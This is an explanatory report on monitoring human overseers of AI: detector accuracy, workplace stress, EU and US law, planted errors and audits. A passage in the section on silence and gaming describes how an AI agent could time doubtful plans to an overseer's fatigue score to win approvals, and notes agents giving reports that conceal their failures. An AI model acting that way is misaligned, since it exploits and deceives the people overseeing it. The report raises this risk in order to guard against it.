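For polygraph screening, the National Research Council saw no scientific basis for using a single numerical scale to weigh staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. The ratios above are invented, so the objection applies to them too. But any policy for responding to alarms involves such a comparison, even if nobody writes it down. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that treating patients at a 5% risk of disease implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19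 times worse than treating someone needlessly. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that dismissed everyone who failed the most sensitive version of the spy test would be accepting about 200 wrongful dismissals for each spy it caught.

A detector should also do better than having no detector. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which concerns screening for opioid misuse, compares each classifier with treating everyone and treating nobody. An employer could make the same comparison for breaks. Suppose that 30 of 100 controllers are impaired, and that a useful break gains 9 points and a needless one loses 1. Giving everyone a break scores 30 × 9 − 70, or 200 points. Giving breaks only to the controllers the detector flags, 24 of them impaired and 11 not, scores 24 × 9 − 11, or 205, which is only slightly better. If only 10 controllers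 are impaired, a break for everyone scores 0 and the detector scores about 58. The detector is most useful when fatigue is common enough to make the alarms believable, but not so common that giving everyone a break works about as well.

### Can a weak detector serve as a first screen?

Supporters of imperfect detectors can reply that an employer could use an alarm from a camera or lie detector only to decide whom to check more carefully, as doctors use mammograms to help decide who needs a biopsy. If people have to fail both tests, and the tests' errors are independent, the overall sensitivity is the product of the two sensitivities, and the overall false-alarm rate is the product of the two false-alarm rates. The second test makes the final alarms more trustworthy, but the process misses more real cases.

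Two-stage testing could work for fatigue. In an invented example, 10 of 100 overseers are impaired. A camera with the same accuracy as before flags 8 of the impaired overseers and about 14 of the others. Those 22 people then take a three-minute reaction test, which is assumed to catch 90% of impaired people and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. About seven impaired people and one or two others fail both tests, so about 83% of the final alarms are correct, up from 36% with the camera alone. The other 78 people don't have to take the reaction test, but the two stages together miss about three of the ten impaired people.

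Gao and colleagues trained a more capable model to re-examine the clips from the freight vehicles. It correctly cleared 93% of the test clips that showed no fatigue, which would cut the 2,065 false alarms to about 145. It also classified 72% of the 218 most dangerous clips as high-risk. But the researchers divided the clips into training and test sets at random instead of by driver, so the model might do less well with new drivers.

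Lie detection has no equivalent of the reaction test. The National Research Council notes that medical screening usually relies on a more accurate follow-up test, and that none exists for the polygraph. Without one, the laboratory in the spy example would need 1,606 detailed investigations to find eight spies. A second lie detector might not help much, because a frightened but honest employee could fail both for the same reason. Even if the two detectors' errors were independent, and the second caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged only 5% of honest people, about 86 employees would fail both tests and only six of them would be spies.

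When a reliable check exists, it may be practical to use it on everyone. If a log shows whether a reviewer opened a file, her employer can check the log for every review. Using a lie detector first to choose which logs to check would only cause the employer to miss some liars.

A weak first screen therefore makes sense when the follow-up is accurate but too expensive or disruptive to use on everyone. The screen also has to catch most real cases, because people who pass it usually get no further check. And an alarm has to do little harm while the person waits for the follow-up, and employers can't assume this. The National Research Council cites a government commission's finding that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The agency had in effect suspended the officers, some for years.

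## What does monitoring do to overseers, and what does the law allow?

An alarm can harm the person it flags, but monitoring also affects overseers who never trigger one. Nearly all the research on these effects concerns ordinary electronic monitoring, in which an employer records phone calls, keystrokes, completed orders and the like. On average, people under such monitoring are slightly more stressed and don't clearly work better. European Union law allows cameras that detect fatigue but bans most systems that infer emotions at work, while US law is strictest about lie detectors.

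### Slightly more stress, no clear gain in performance

Two teams have pooled the research. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a preliminary analysis, combined 73 groups of participants with 17,512 people in all. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 groups, many probably from the same studies. Both teams report correlations, and a positive number means that monitored people had more of something:

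| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel, König and Lazar |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Feeling that the employer invades their privacy | 0.34 | not analysed |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | not analysed | 0.09 |

Both teams found a clear link between monitoring and stress, but neither found one between monitoring and overall performance. The effect on stress is small. If an employer monitored half its staff and stress followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.19, it would be about 61%, compared with 50% if monitoring had no effect.

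Ravid and colleagues did find a small gain, 0.11, when they counted only performance on core tasks. But in a later review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) judges the overall effect on performance to be neutral. He suggests the averages may be small because opposite effects cancel out. For example, monitoring might make one reviewer read more carefully and another hurry to keep her numbers up.

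It is less certain that monitoring causes the stress. Siegel, König and Lazar found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in workplaces but 0.00 in laboratories. Most of the workplace studies compared existing groups or relied on surveys, so stressful workplaces may monitor their staff more. The laboratory studies were mostly experiments, which are better at showing cause, but some were very short. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which can't show what a year of monitoring would do to an air traffic controller.

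Monitoring an overseer's body could well have larger effects than these averages suggest. Half of the studies in the 2022 analysis are from 2009 or earlier, and much of the workplace research was done in call centres. Ravid and colleagues class monitoring of thoughts, feelings and physiology as the most invasive kind, ahead of tracking location or typing speed.

Showing people their results may also harm them. In studies where the monitoring system gave workers feedback, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction. In studies where it didn't, the correlations were −0.02 and −0.10. Something other than feedback may explain these differences, since the studies may have differed in other ways. Still, although truck drivers slept longer on their days off when researchers gave them feedback on their alertness, an overseer who slept more because of such feedback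 might also dislike her job more.

### When workers accept monitoring

People seem to mind monitoring less when it is meant to keep someone safe. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.05 with work attitudes when its purpose was administrative or safety-related, as with police body cameras, and −0.20 when its purpose was to appraise performance, prevent losses or raise profits. The 0.05 figure comes from only three groups of participants, though, and Siegel, König and Lazar found no clear differences between the purposes they could compare.

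Reactions to monitoring also depend on who sees the data. In *Who's watching you?* (Wolff, Niessen and colleagues, 2025), 886 people responded to descriptions of workplaces with monitoring systems. According to *Article published* (2025), a summary from the researchers' university, FAU, when managers had access to the data, participants accepted the systems less, felt that the monitoring invaded their privacy more, and were more anxious about being judged. Other features of the social setting made little difference. Because the workplaces were imagined, the study measures what people expect to feel.

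Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* reports that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish, and that people react worse to monitoring that is continuous or unpredictable. A camera that checks an overseer's eyelids all night is continuous, so its operator has even more reason to keep the readings out of disciplinary files.

However, an employer can't rely on good intentions to remove the stress. Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 organisations in Germany. Workers under more monitoring reported more stress. This link was no weaker where workers thought the monitoring was meant to help them develop, where supervisors consulted their staff, or where the works council, which represents employees, had more influence. A hospital that keeps the camera's readings of its radiologists from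 managers will probably meet less resistance, but some radiologists may still find the camera stressful.

### Silence, gaming and an AI system that can see fatigue

Overseers have to be willing to admit when they are unfit and to object to what a machine proposes. Monitoring can discourage both.

A controller who notices at 3 a.m. that she is getting drowsy might normally ask a colleague to take over. If a fatigue alert would go on her record, she has a reason to drink another coffee, keep her eyes wide open and say nothing. The employer would then have an unreliable alarm and would no longer hear from her when she is tired.

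Objecting to an AI system can be stressful. A radiologist who overrules a tool may have a racing heart because she knows the consequences of being wrong. If her wristband marks her as stressed, a manager could dismiss her objection without looking at the scan. After a few such episodes, she might find it easier to agree with the tool. None of the studies above tested this, but it is plausible, since people in Wolff and colleagues' study felt anxious about managers seeing their data. A hospital could reduce the risk by forbidding anyone to use her readings when judging whether she was right to intervene.

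When a reading has consequences, people also have a reason to change it without changing the condition it measures. Comparing each person with their own baseline, as the Lincoln Laboratory researchers proposed, makes this easy. Suppose an alarm sounds when a reviewer has four more lapses on a reaction test than she had when rested. If she normally has one lapse, the alarm sounds at five. But if she deliberately responds slowly during calibration and records five lapses, it won't sound until nine.

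Researchers usually test detectors on volunteers who have no reason to cheat, so the published accuracy may not last. In the earlier example of 100 overseers, 10 of them impaired, the camera caught 8, and 36% of its alarms were correct. If a quarter of the impaired overseers learn to fool it completely, it catches 6 on average, and 29% of its alarms are correct. Managers could also game the system by raising the threshold for an alert, for example if their bonus depends on a low number of fatigue alerts.

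The data could also be dangerous if it reached the AI system under oversight. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on user approvals can already reward plans that get past inattentive overseers. An agent that could see its overseer's fatigue score could also learn when to present them. Suppose a reviewer approves a doubtful plan 60% of the time when she is alert and 80% of the time when she is tired. An agent rewarded for approvals during training would get more of them by presenting such plans when her score is high, even if nobody intended it to. This risk is still hypothetical, but Mitchell and colleagues also note that agents can give reports that conceal their failures, and a tired overseer is less likely to notice.

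In general, neither the AI system being overseen nor the team that trains it should have access to the overseer's readings. The overseer should see them first. Whoever arranges relief may need to know that the overseer should take a break, but doesn't need to know her heart rate and shouldn't decide her pay. If software adjusts the display to her workload, as in the Toulouse air traffic experiment, it can run separately from the system whose recommendations she is checking.

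Even with the data kept separate, an agent could infer tiredness from the time of day or from how quickly someone clicks "approve", so its developers would also need to test whether it behaves differently when scrutiny is weak.

### Unequal errors and health data

A detector can be accurate on average and still be wrong about some people. For example, the eyelid measure PERCLOS missed impairment in older drivers, and emotion software wrongly labeled some people as afraid because they had large eyes.

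Suppose a camera wrongly flags most alert controllers as tired in 1% of ten-minute windows, but flags those with naturally heavy eyelids in 3%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an eight-hour shift is 38% for most controllers and 77% for those with heavy eyelids. If the employer sends controllers home after an alarm, the second group loses more work and looks less reliable, despite being just as alert. The employer could raise the threshold for that group, but the camera would then miss more of them when they were tired.

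Even identical error rates can lead to unequal treatment, because a larger share of alarms is false in groups where fatigue is rarer. If a day team used the camera from the earlier example and only 1% of its members were impaired, a supervisor who trusted every alarm would be wrong about 19 out of 20 flagged people. If older staff mostly work days, age could seem to be the cause of these false alarms when the actual cause is the low rate of impairment on the day team.

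Sensors can also reveal things unrelated to oversight. Heart and sleep data may hint at a pregnancy, an illness or a sick child at home. A ring that an employee wears at home collects data about her private life as well as her fitness for the next shift. An employer who collected the data to plan rest might later be tempted to use it to decide whom to promote or make redundant.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection and restricts its reuse for incompatible purposes. An overseer's consent is a weak safeguard, because she may not feel free to refuse her employer. It is safer not to keep the data. A system can suggest a break and then delete the video, without building up a record that someone else might want later.

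### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The Commission's original 2021 proposal didn't include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

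The lawmakers explain their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems* lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are close to the concerns Barrett and colleagues raised about reading faces. It also lists possible discrimination and the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

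The ban does not cover fatigue. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists anger, embarrassment and satisfaction among the emotions but excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue". It gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Since pilots and drivers are only examples, the same reasoning should apply to air traffic controllers.

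The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how it interprets the ban. Software may register that an employee is smiling, but it may not infer that she is happy. It also may not infer from an employee's frown that he is angry with customers, even if the result is called an "attitude" instead of an emotion. It may infer that a pilot is tired and suggest a break.

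The Commission applies the ban to systems that infer intentions as well as emotions, although Article 5 mentions only emotions. It also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behaviour. The law firm Freshfields counts facial expressions, posture and typing patterns as biometric data. A system that analyses how a reviewer types could therefore fall under the ban, but one that analyses only the words of her report would not.

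According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the Commission doesn't extend the exception for medical and safety uses to general wellbeing, so an employer can't use it to justify a system that detects burnout or depression. A system that does fall under the exception still counts as high-risk, which brings further duties.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on these questions, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). A system that the ban doesn't cover may still be unlawful under other rules, including the GDPR, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

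### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of the ban on inferring emotions at work did not change. The law added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans apply from 2 December 2026, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines don't cover them, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

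Other changes in the amendment do affect overseers. Employers can now use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check a wider range of AI systems for bias. This could help an employer find out whether a fatigue camera makes more mistakes with some groups. Employers may use sensitive data only if the check is impossible with other data, including artificial or anonymised data. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment doesn't require employers to carry out these checks.

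The duty to train staff became weaker. Employers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. This change may matter more for oversight than any rule about cameras, because a radiologist who doesn't understand how her tool fails will miss errors even when she is well rested.

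The amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to euaiact.com's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months, to December 2027, for the uses the Act lists, such as managing workers, and 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Article 14, which requires human oversight, is one of the delayed rules. Providers will have to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article doesn't mention fatigue or require employers to monitor anyone's body. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether people can realistically do all this at every decision. An employer could respond by giving overseers more time and fewer decisions, so Article 14 alone is a weak justification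 for monitoring them with a camera.

The Act allows stricter national rules and collective agreements that protect workers. In Germany, for example, an employer must involve the works council before introducing a monitoring system. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't restrict a European navy that monitored its sailors.

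### Polygraphs and nuclear plants in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal ban on inferring emotions at work, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 restricts the use of lie detectors. Most private employers may not require or ask a worker or job applicant to take a lie detector test, and may not punish anyone for refusing. The law covers voice stress analysers and similar devices as well as polygraphs, if someone uses them to give an opinion on a person's honesty.

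The law has large exemptions. It doesn't apply to federal, state or local government employers, and the federal government may give polygraph tests to some contractors' staff in defence, intelligence and nuclear weapons work. Private security firms may test some job applicants, and companies that handle controlled drugs may test some applicants and some existing staff.

Any other private employer may request a polygraph test only while investigating a specific economic loss or injury to its business, such as theft or sabotage. The worker must have had access to the property, and the employer must reasonably suspect that she was involved and explain that suspicion in writing. Even then, the employer can't dismiss her because of the test result alone. These conditions largely confine private employers to tests about specific incidents, for which the scientific evidence is less weak than for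 screening.

Fatigue rules for US nuclear plants rely on limits to working hours and on human judgement instead of sensors. The version the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2008 limited key staff, such as reactor operators, to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. Workers normally needed a 10-hour break between shifts. They could declare themselves too tired to work, and plants trained staff to notice signs of fatigue in their colleagues.

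When someone seemed tired or reported being tired, a trained person had to assess them face to face. The assessor couldn't conclude that a worker was fit merely because the worker had stayed within the hour limits. This assessment can catch someone who slept badly before a legal shift, which hour limits alone would miss. But it also depends on people speaking up, which they are less likely to do if they expect to suffer for it.

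### A drowsiness camera, a stress wristband and a lie detector

A camera that only estimates a controller's sleepiness from her eyelids doesn't infer an emotion, so the EU's ban shouldn't apply. If the same product also infers that she is bored or frustrated, the ban probably applies. Turning that feature off may not exempt the seller, because the Commission notes that a product's capability to infer emotions can matter when a company puts it on the market. The employer must also comply with the GDPR. If the employer uses the camera's output to help assign tasks, the system may count as high-risk under the Act's rules on managing workers.

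In the United States, the polygraph law wouldn't apply to the camera, because the camera doesn't assess honesty. Under the 2008 nuclear rules, a plant could assess an operator because of an alarm, but the alarm couldn't replace a face-to-face assessment.

A stress wristband is harder to classify. Stress is partly physical, and Recital 18 lists it neither as an emotion nor as a physical state. But the Commission interprets "emotion" broadly and excludes general wellbeing from the safety exception, so a wristband that shows a hospital which radiologists are anxious would probably be illegal in the EU. A device that estimates only mental workload, so that software can postpone minor alerts, would be easier to defend legally, but the employer would be relying on a distinction between workload and stress that is hard to make with sensors.

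In the United States, the wristband might count as a medical examination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. An employer that requires current staff to undergo such an examination must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That would be hard to show for a stress score, because these scores poorly match what people report.

Lie detectors face the tightest limits. As the Commission reads the EU ban, it covers software that judges from a reviewer's face or voice whether she means to mislead, because that software infers an intention from biometric data. A seller could argue in court that Article 5 mentions only emotions. The ban does not cover software that analyses only her written reports, or a traditional polygraph whose charts a human examiner interprets without AI, although other laws may restrict both.

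In the United States, what the law allows depends mostly on who the employer is. A government agency could polygraph an analyst who oversees an AI system. A private software company could ask a developer to take a polygraph test if it had good reason to suspect her of helping to sabotage its product, but not just to find out whether she reads the code she approves.

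## Is it better to test the oversight than the overseer?

An employer can test whether a developer reads the code she approves by planting a known mistake in it and seeing whether she catches it. This avoids having to guess from her eyelids or voice whether she is fit to do the job. Employers can also study how people review, estimate workload from working conditions, or arrange the work so that one person's tiredness matters less. Planted errors have the longest record of these methods, but they give results slowly.

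### Fake guns in real luggage

The idea predates airport security. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something like it for radar operators and factory inspectors.

Many airports now use a version called threat image projection. Software adds a pre-recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the bag's X-ray again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. Her score is the share of planted threats she catches.

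According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, planted threats also help screeners do the job. People are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare, and screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so without planted threats they get almost no feedback. Overseers of AI increasingly have the same problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as AI systems become more accurate, their errors become rarer and people miss a larger share of them.

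*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether airport screeners who catch more planted threats also catch more real prohibited items. It compared screeners' scores on about 1.2 million planted threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted threats also caught more real items. Their odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in score.

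No fatigue, stress or lie detector has comparable evidence for people who oversee AI. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones, so someone who catches 90% of planted items may stop fewer than 90% of real threats. Some planted images are also too easy to recognise. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of them looked unrealistic.

### Fourteen out of twenty

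Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors during a shift. Her score is 70%, but she may have been lucky or unlucky with those 20. The 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so she could be missing about half of the errors or only about one in seven. If she caught 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%.

One shift is therefore weak evidence of whether she was tired. If fatigue had cut her true catch rate from 70% to 50%, she would still catch at least 12 of the 20 about a quarter of the time.

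That calculation treats all planted errors as equally hard, which they aren't. The defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment varied greatly in difficulty, and a reviewer's score would depend heavily on which errors she got. Buser and colleagues accounted for varying difficulty by measuring reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 planted threats per screener. The screeners saw about 345 every six months, or roughly two a day.

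An employer whose staff review AI-written code would have to wait even longer. If a reviewer handles 50 changes a day and 2.9% contain a planted error, the rate at that airport, she will see about three planted errors every two days and need roughly seven months of working days to reach 214.

As screeners improved, or perhaps grew familiar with the images, their average catch rate rose above 90%, which made it harder to tell them apart by their scores. In the last six months of the study, each screener had to see 324 planted threats for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% had seen fewer. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images before this happens.

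Pooled scores are useful much sooner than individual ones. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of planted threats in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. A company with 50 reviewers could combine their results to learn whether they miss more errors in the third hour than in the first, even if no individual's score was reliable. It could then shorten everyone's sessions without deciding who was tired.

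### Planting errors in an AI system's work

Researchers have several times planted errors in AI output, such as the dangerous commands Anthropic used and the silent defects in the coding experiment. But each person saw only one or two of these errors, so the results show how groups of people did in a test, not how well any one overseer does her job. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in its field. It describes one design with careful checkpoints for analysts, but the design's creators did not test whether analysts catch the agent's errors at those checkpoints.

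Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, came closer to routine testing. They gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested code one line at a time and occasionally suggested a line that didn't fit, such as one that counted down when the program needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single keystroke tended to fail more of these checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Some of that correlation is inevitable, because anyone who accepts every suggestion will accept the bad ones too.

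Passing the checks barely predicted whether a student's finished program worked (the correlation between failing checks and passing the program's tests was −0.17). A student can accept a bad line and repair it later, or reject every bad line and still not know how to solve the problem. An employer would need its own version of the airport's covert tests before using planted errors to judge anyone.

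Planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes that matter. If a company plants misspelled variable names, its reviewers will get good at finding misspellings but may still approve a billing program that ignores refunds. The scoring should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. The airport system in Buser and colleagues' study couldn't count them properly, because screeners also reject bags for harmless items such as oversized bottles of liquid.

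Reviewers might also start to assume that every error is a test. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who flags something and learns that it was not planted may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A reviewer could make the same mistake about a real flaw in an agent's code. The company must also keep planted flaws from reaching customers, for example by removing each one automatically as soon as the reviewer decides.

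### Time, disagreement and questions

An employer can also measure how people review in their ordinary work, without planting test cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest three warning signs that an overseer has stopped paying attention: she reviews faster while approving just as much, disagrees with the agent less often, or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign has other possible explanations.

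A reviewer may speed up because she has become more skilled or because the changes are simpler. Slowness is also ambiguous. People in the coding experiment took almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect, but they probably used some of that time to fix it. Among students in Hutchison and colleagues' study, those who looked at suggestions for longer failed slightly fewer checks but did slightly worse on the task. Some may have looked longer because they were stuck.

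Reviewers may disagree with an agent less often because the agent has improved. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents for open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their first.

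Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than growing, well-founded trust. The changes weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. But they didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so they can't rule out that reviewers were right to approve more of it. Planting errors of constant difficulty could test this. If reviewers approved more changes but still caught as many planted errors, their trust would be justified.

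In the same study, the typical time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the changes were mostly waiting in a queue, so an employer who took the increase as a sign of more careful review could be misled.

People also disagree less when disagreeing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions if correcting them took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Approvals also don't capture all disagreement. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). An employer who counted only refused requests would judge them less careful than beginners.

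The third sign, requests for evidence, is a new proposal from Mitchell and colleagues, and the coding experiment suggests that simply counting requests would not work. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants did some extra checking in 92% of the silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but fixed many more of the defects in the second. They had got better at choosing and interpreting checks. An expert may also ask for no evidence because she already knows where to look.

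Asking reviewers how carefully they checked may be surprisingly useful. Sixteen participants caught one of two silent defects, and on a five-point scale they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the defect they caught. But finding it may have raised their opinion of their own effort, and people would probably rate themselves less honestly if a manager read the ratings.

Any of these measures would become less useful if employers made it a target. If an employer requires at least five minutes per review, some reviewers will leave the window open and do something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also point out that the measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to appraise staff.

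### Monitoring the submarine instead of the sailor

Conklin, Gao and North's proposal for submarines avoids measuring the overseer at all. Their example is a fire control technician, who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons. In their scheme, the same sailor would also review an AI system's explanations of suspicious activity on a network of nearly a thousand devices. The submarine already records what it is doing, so software could use those records to estimate how busy the control room is:

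| What the submarine records | Estimated load |
|---|---|
| A powered weapon, a torpedo in the water or a man overboard | High |
| Travelling on the surface or at periscope depth | High |
| More than 15 vessels being tracked | High |
| Three or more manoeuvres in the past hour | High |
| 5 to 15 vessels being tracked | Medium |
| On the surface to communicate, or in dock | Medium |
| Running deep | Low |
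| Training displays in use | Low |

The software would separately estimate how exposed the submarine is to cyberattack, which mainly depends on whether its communications are on. During a routine communications session, the crew has time and the submarine is exposed, so more alerts would reach the technician. When the submarine is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection, the software would hold back minor alerts.

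For each alert, the system would choose among four actions. It could let the AI handle the alert and keep a record, show the technician only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask him to check all the reasoning, or, when the submarine can communicate, send the case to experts on shore. As the crew gets busier, the AI would handle more alerts alone.

Reducing human review when the crew is busy near other ships is risky, because they may then be least able to recover from an attack. Conklin and colleagues would therefore save every alert the AI handled alone for a later audit, and regularly make the technician review some alerts that the system would otherwise have hidden. These reviews are also meant to stop him from trusting the AI too much.

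They call their central claim, that the submarine's activity predicts how badly people review, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". The thresholds in the table still need calibrating. The estimate is also for the whole room, so a technician who slept three hours gets the same score as one who slept eight. But it requires no sensors on anyone's body, and other workplaces could test it cheaply. For example, an air traffic control centre could compare the number of aircraft in each sector with the errors its controllers miss in a simulator.

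### Sleep, shifts and breaks

A manager can often predict sleepiness before a shift begins, while there is still time to change the rota. Mathematical models of fatigue combine how long someone has been awake, how much they have slept recently and the time on their body clock. At 4 a.m., a controller who has been awake since 7 a.m. the previous day has gone 21 hours without sleep, while a colleague who slept until 8 p.m. has been awake for only eight. Their body clocks may make both of them sleepy, but a model would predict much greater impairment in the first controller.

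In the study of truck drivers described earlier, fatigue predicted from sleep patterns was linked to hard braking, so such predictions can be informative about performance at work. Predictions based only on the rota depend on the assumption that people sleep when they are off duty, which new parents often can't. These predictions are also for an average person, and some people cope with lost sleep much better than others.

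A three-minute reaction test at the start of the shift can catch some of what the model misses, in time to replace the controller before she takes over a sector. But a pass at 10 p.m. doesn't show that she will be alert at 4 a.m.

Breaks and rotation don't require measuring anyone. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how performance changes over that time. For AI oversight, Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, including versions of the same task with and without AI. That could preserve skills as well as attention. A break alone may do little for a developer who has approved fifty harmless commands and expects the next one to be harmless too. An occasional planted error might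 do more, because it gives her a reason to expect otherwise.

Even sensible changes to how overseers work need testing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own view before seeing the AI's, so that its answer doesn't sway them. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system that the researchers made steadily less reliable. Physicians who decided first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. The study covered one skill, and more than a third of the participants were still in training, but it gives employers a reason to test the method with planted errors before relying on it.

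### A second pair of eyes

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and miss them independently, together they catch 91%. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors. Suppose half of the errors are hard, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only about 85%.

A second reviewer is most useful if she makes different mistakes from the first. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Errors overlapped less between people and an AI model than between two models, which favours having a person among the reviewers.

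Giving a second reviewer AI help can undo the advantage of having one. Groups of three people working without help correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. When Sonnet supplied three possible answers to choose from, the figure fell to 20.6%. This comparison was not designed to prove cause, but it suggests that a second reviewer should judge an agent's work without first seeing another model's verdict.

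Someone also has to decide who is right when the reviewers disagree. Shi and colleagues tried many ways for software to choose between the human and AI answers. Even the best versions were, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever source was more accurate overall. A second reviewer can also make the first one careless. Gaube and colleagues worked through an example of AI in hiring and found that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

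### Catching dishonesty without a lie detector

If a reviewer writes "reviewed, no issues", her employer can check the records of which files she opened and which tests she ran. Unlike a lie detector, these records provide evidence about the particular claim, and being nervous doesn't make an honest reviewer look guilty. The records have to be complete, and neither the reviewer nor the AI agent should be able to edit them. Even then, they can't prove that she read the files she opened.

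In an audit, a senior colleague repeats a random sample of reviews and looks for problems that the first reviewer should have found. If someone skips one review in ten and the auditor can recognise a skipped review, checking 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one. The auditor still has to find out why the review was skipped, because an exhausted reviewer and a dishonest one may produce the same poor work.

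Random audits are much worse at finding a single bribe. If a reviewer takes money to approve one dangerous system and the company audits 5% of approvals, it has a 5% chance of checking that one. For decisions that serious, it makes more sense to audit every approval, or to require approval from two people who don't report to each other. An outsider would then have to corrupt or deceive both. This protection doesn't depend on polygraph tests or on anyone recognising a liar.

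### Four hours or two seconds

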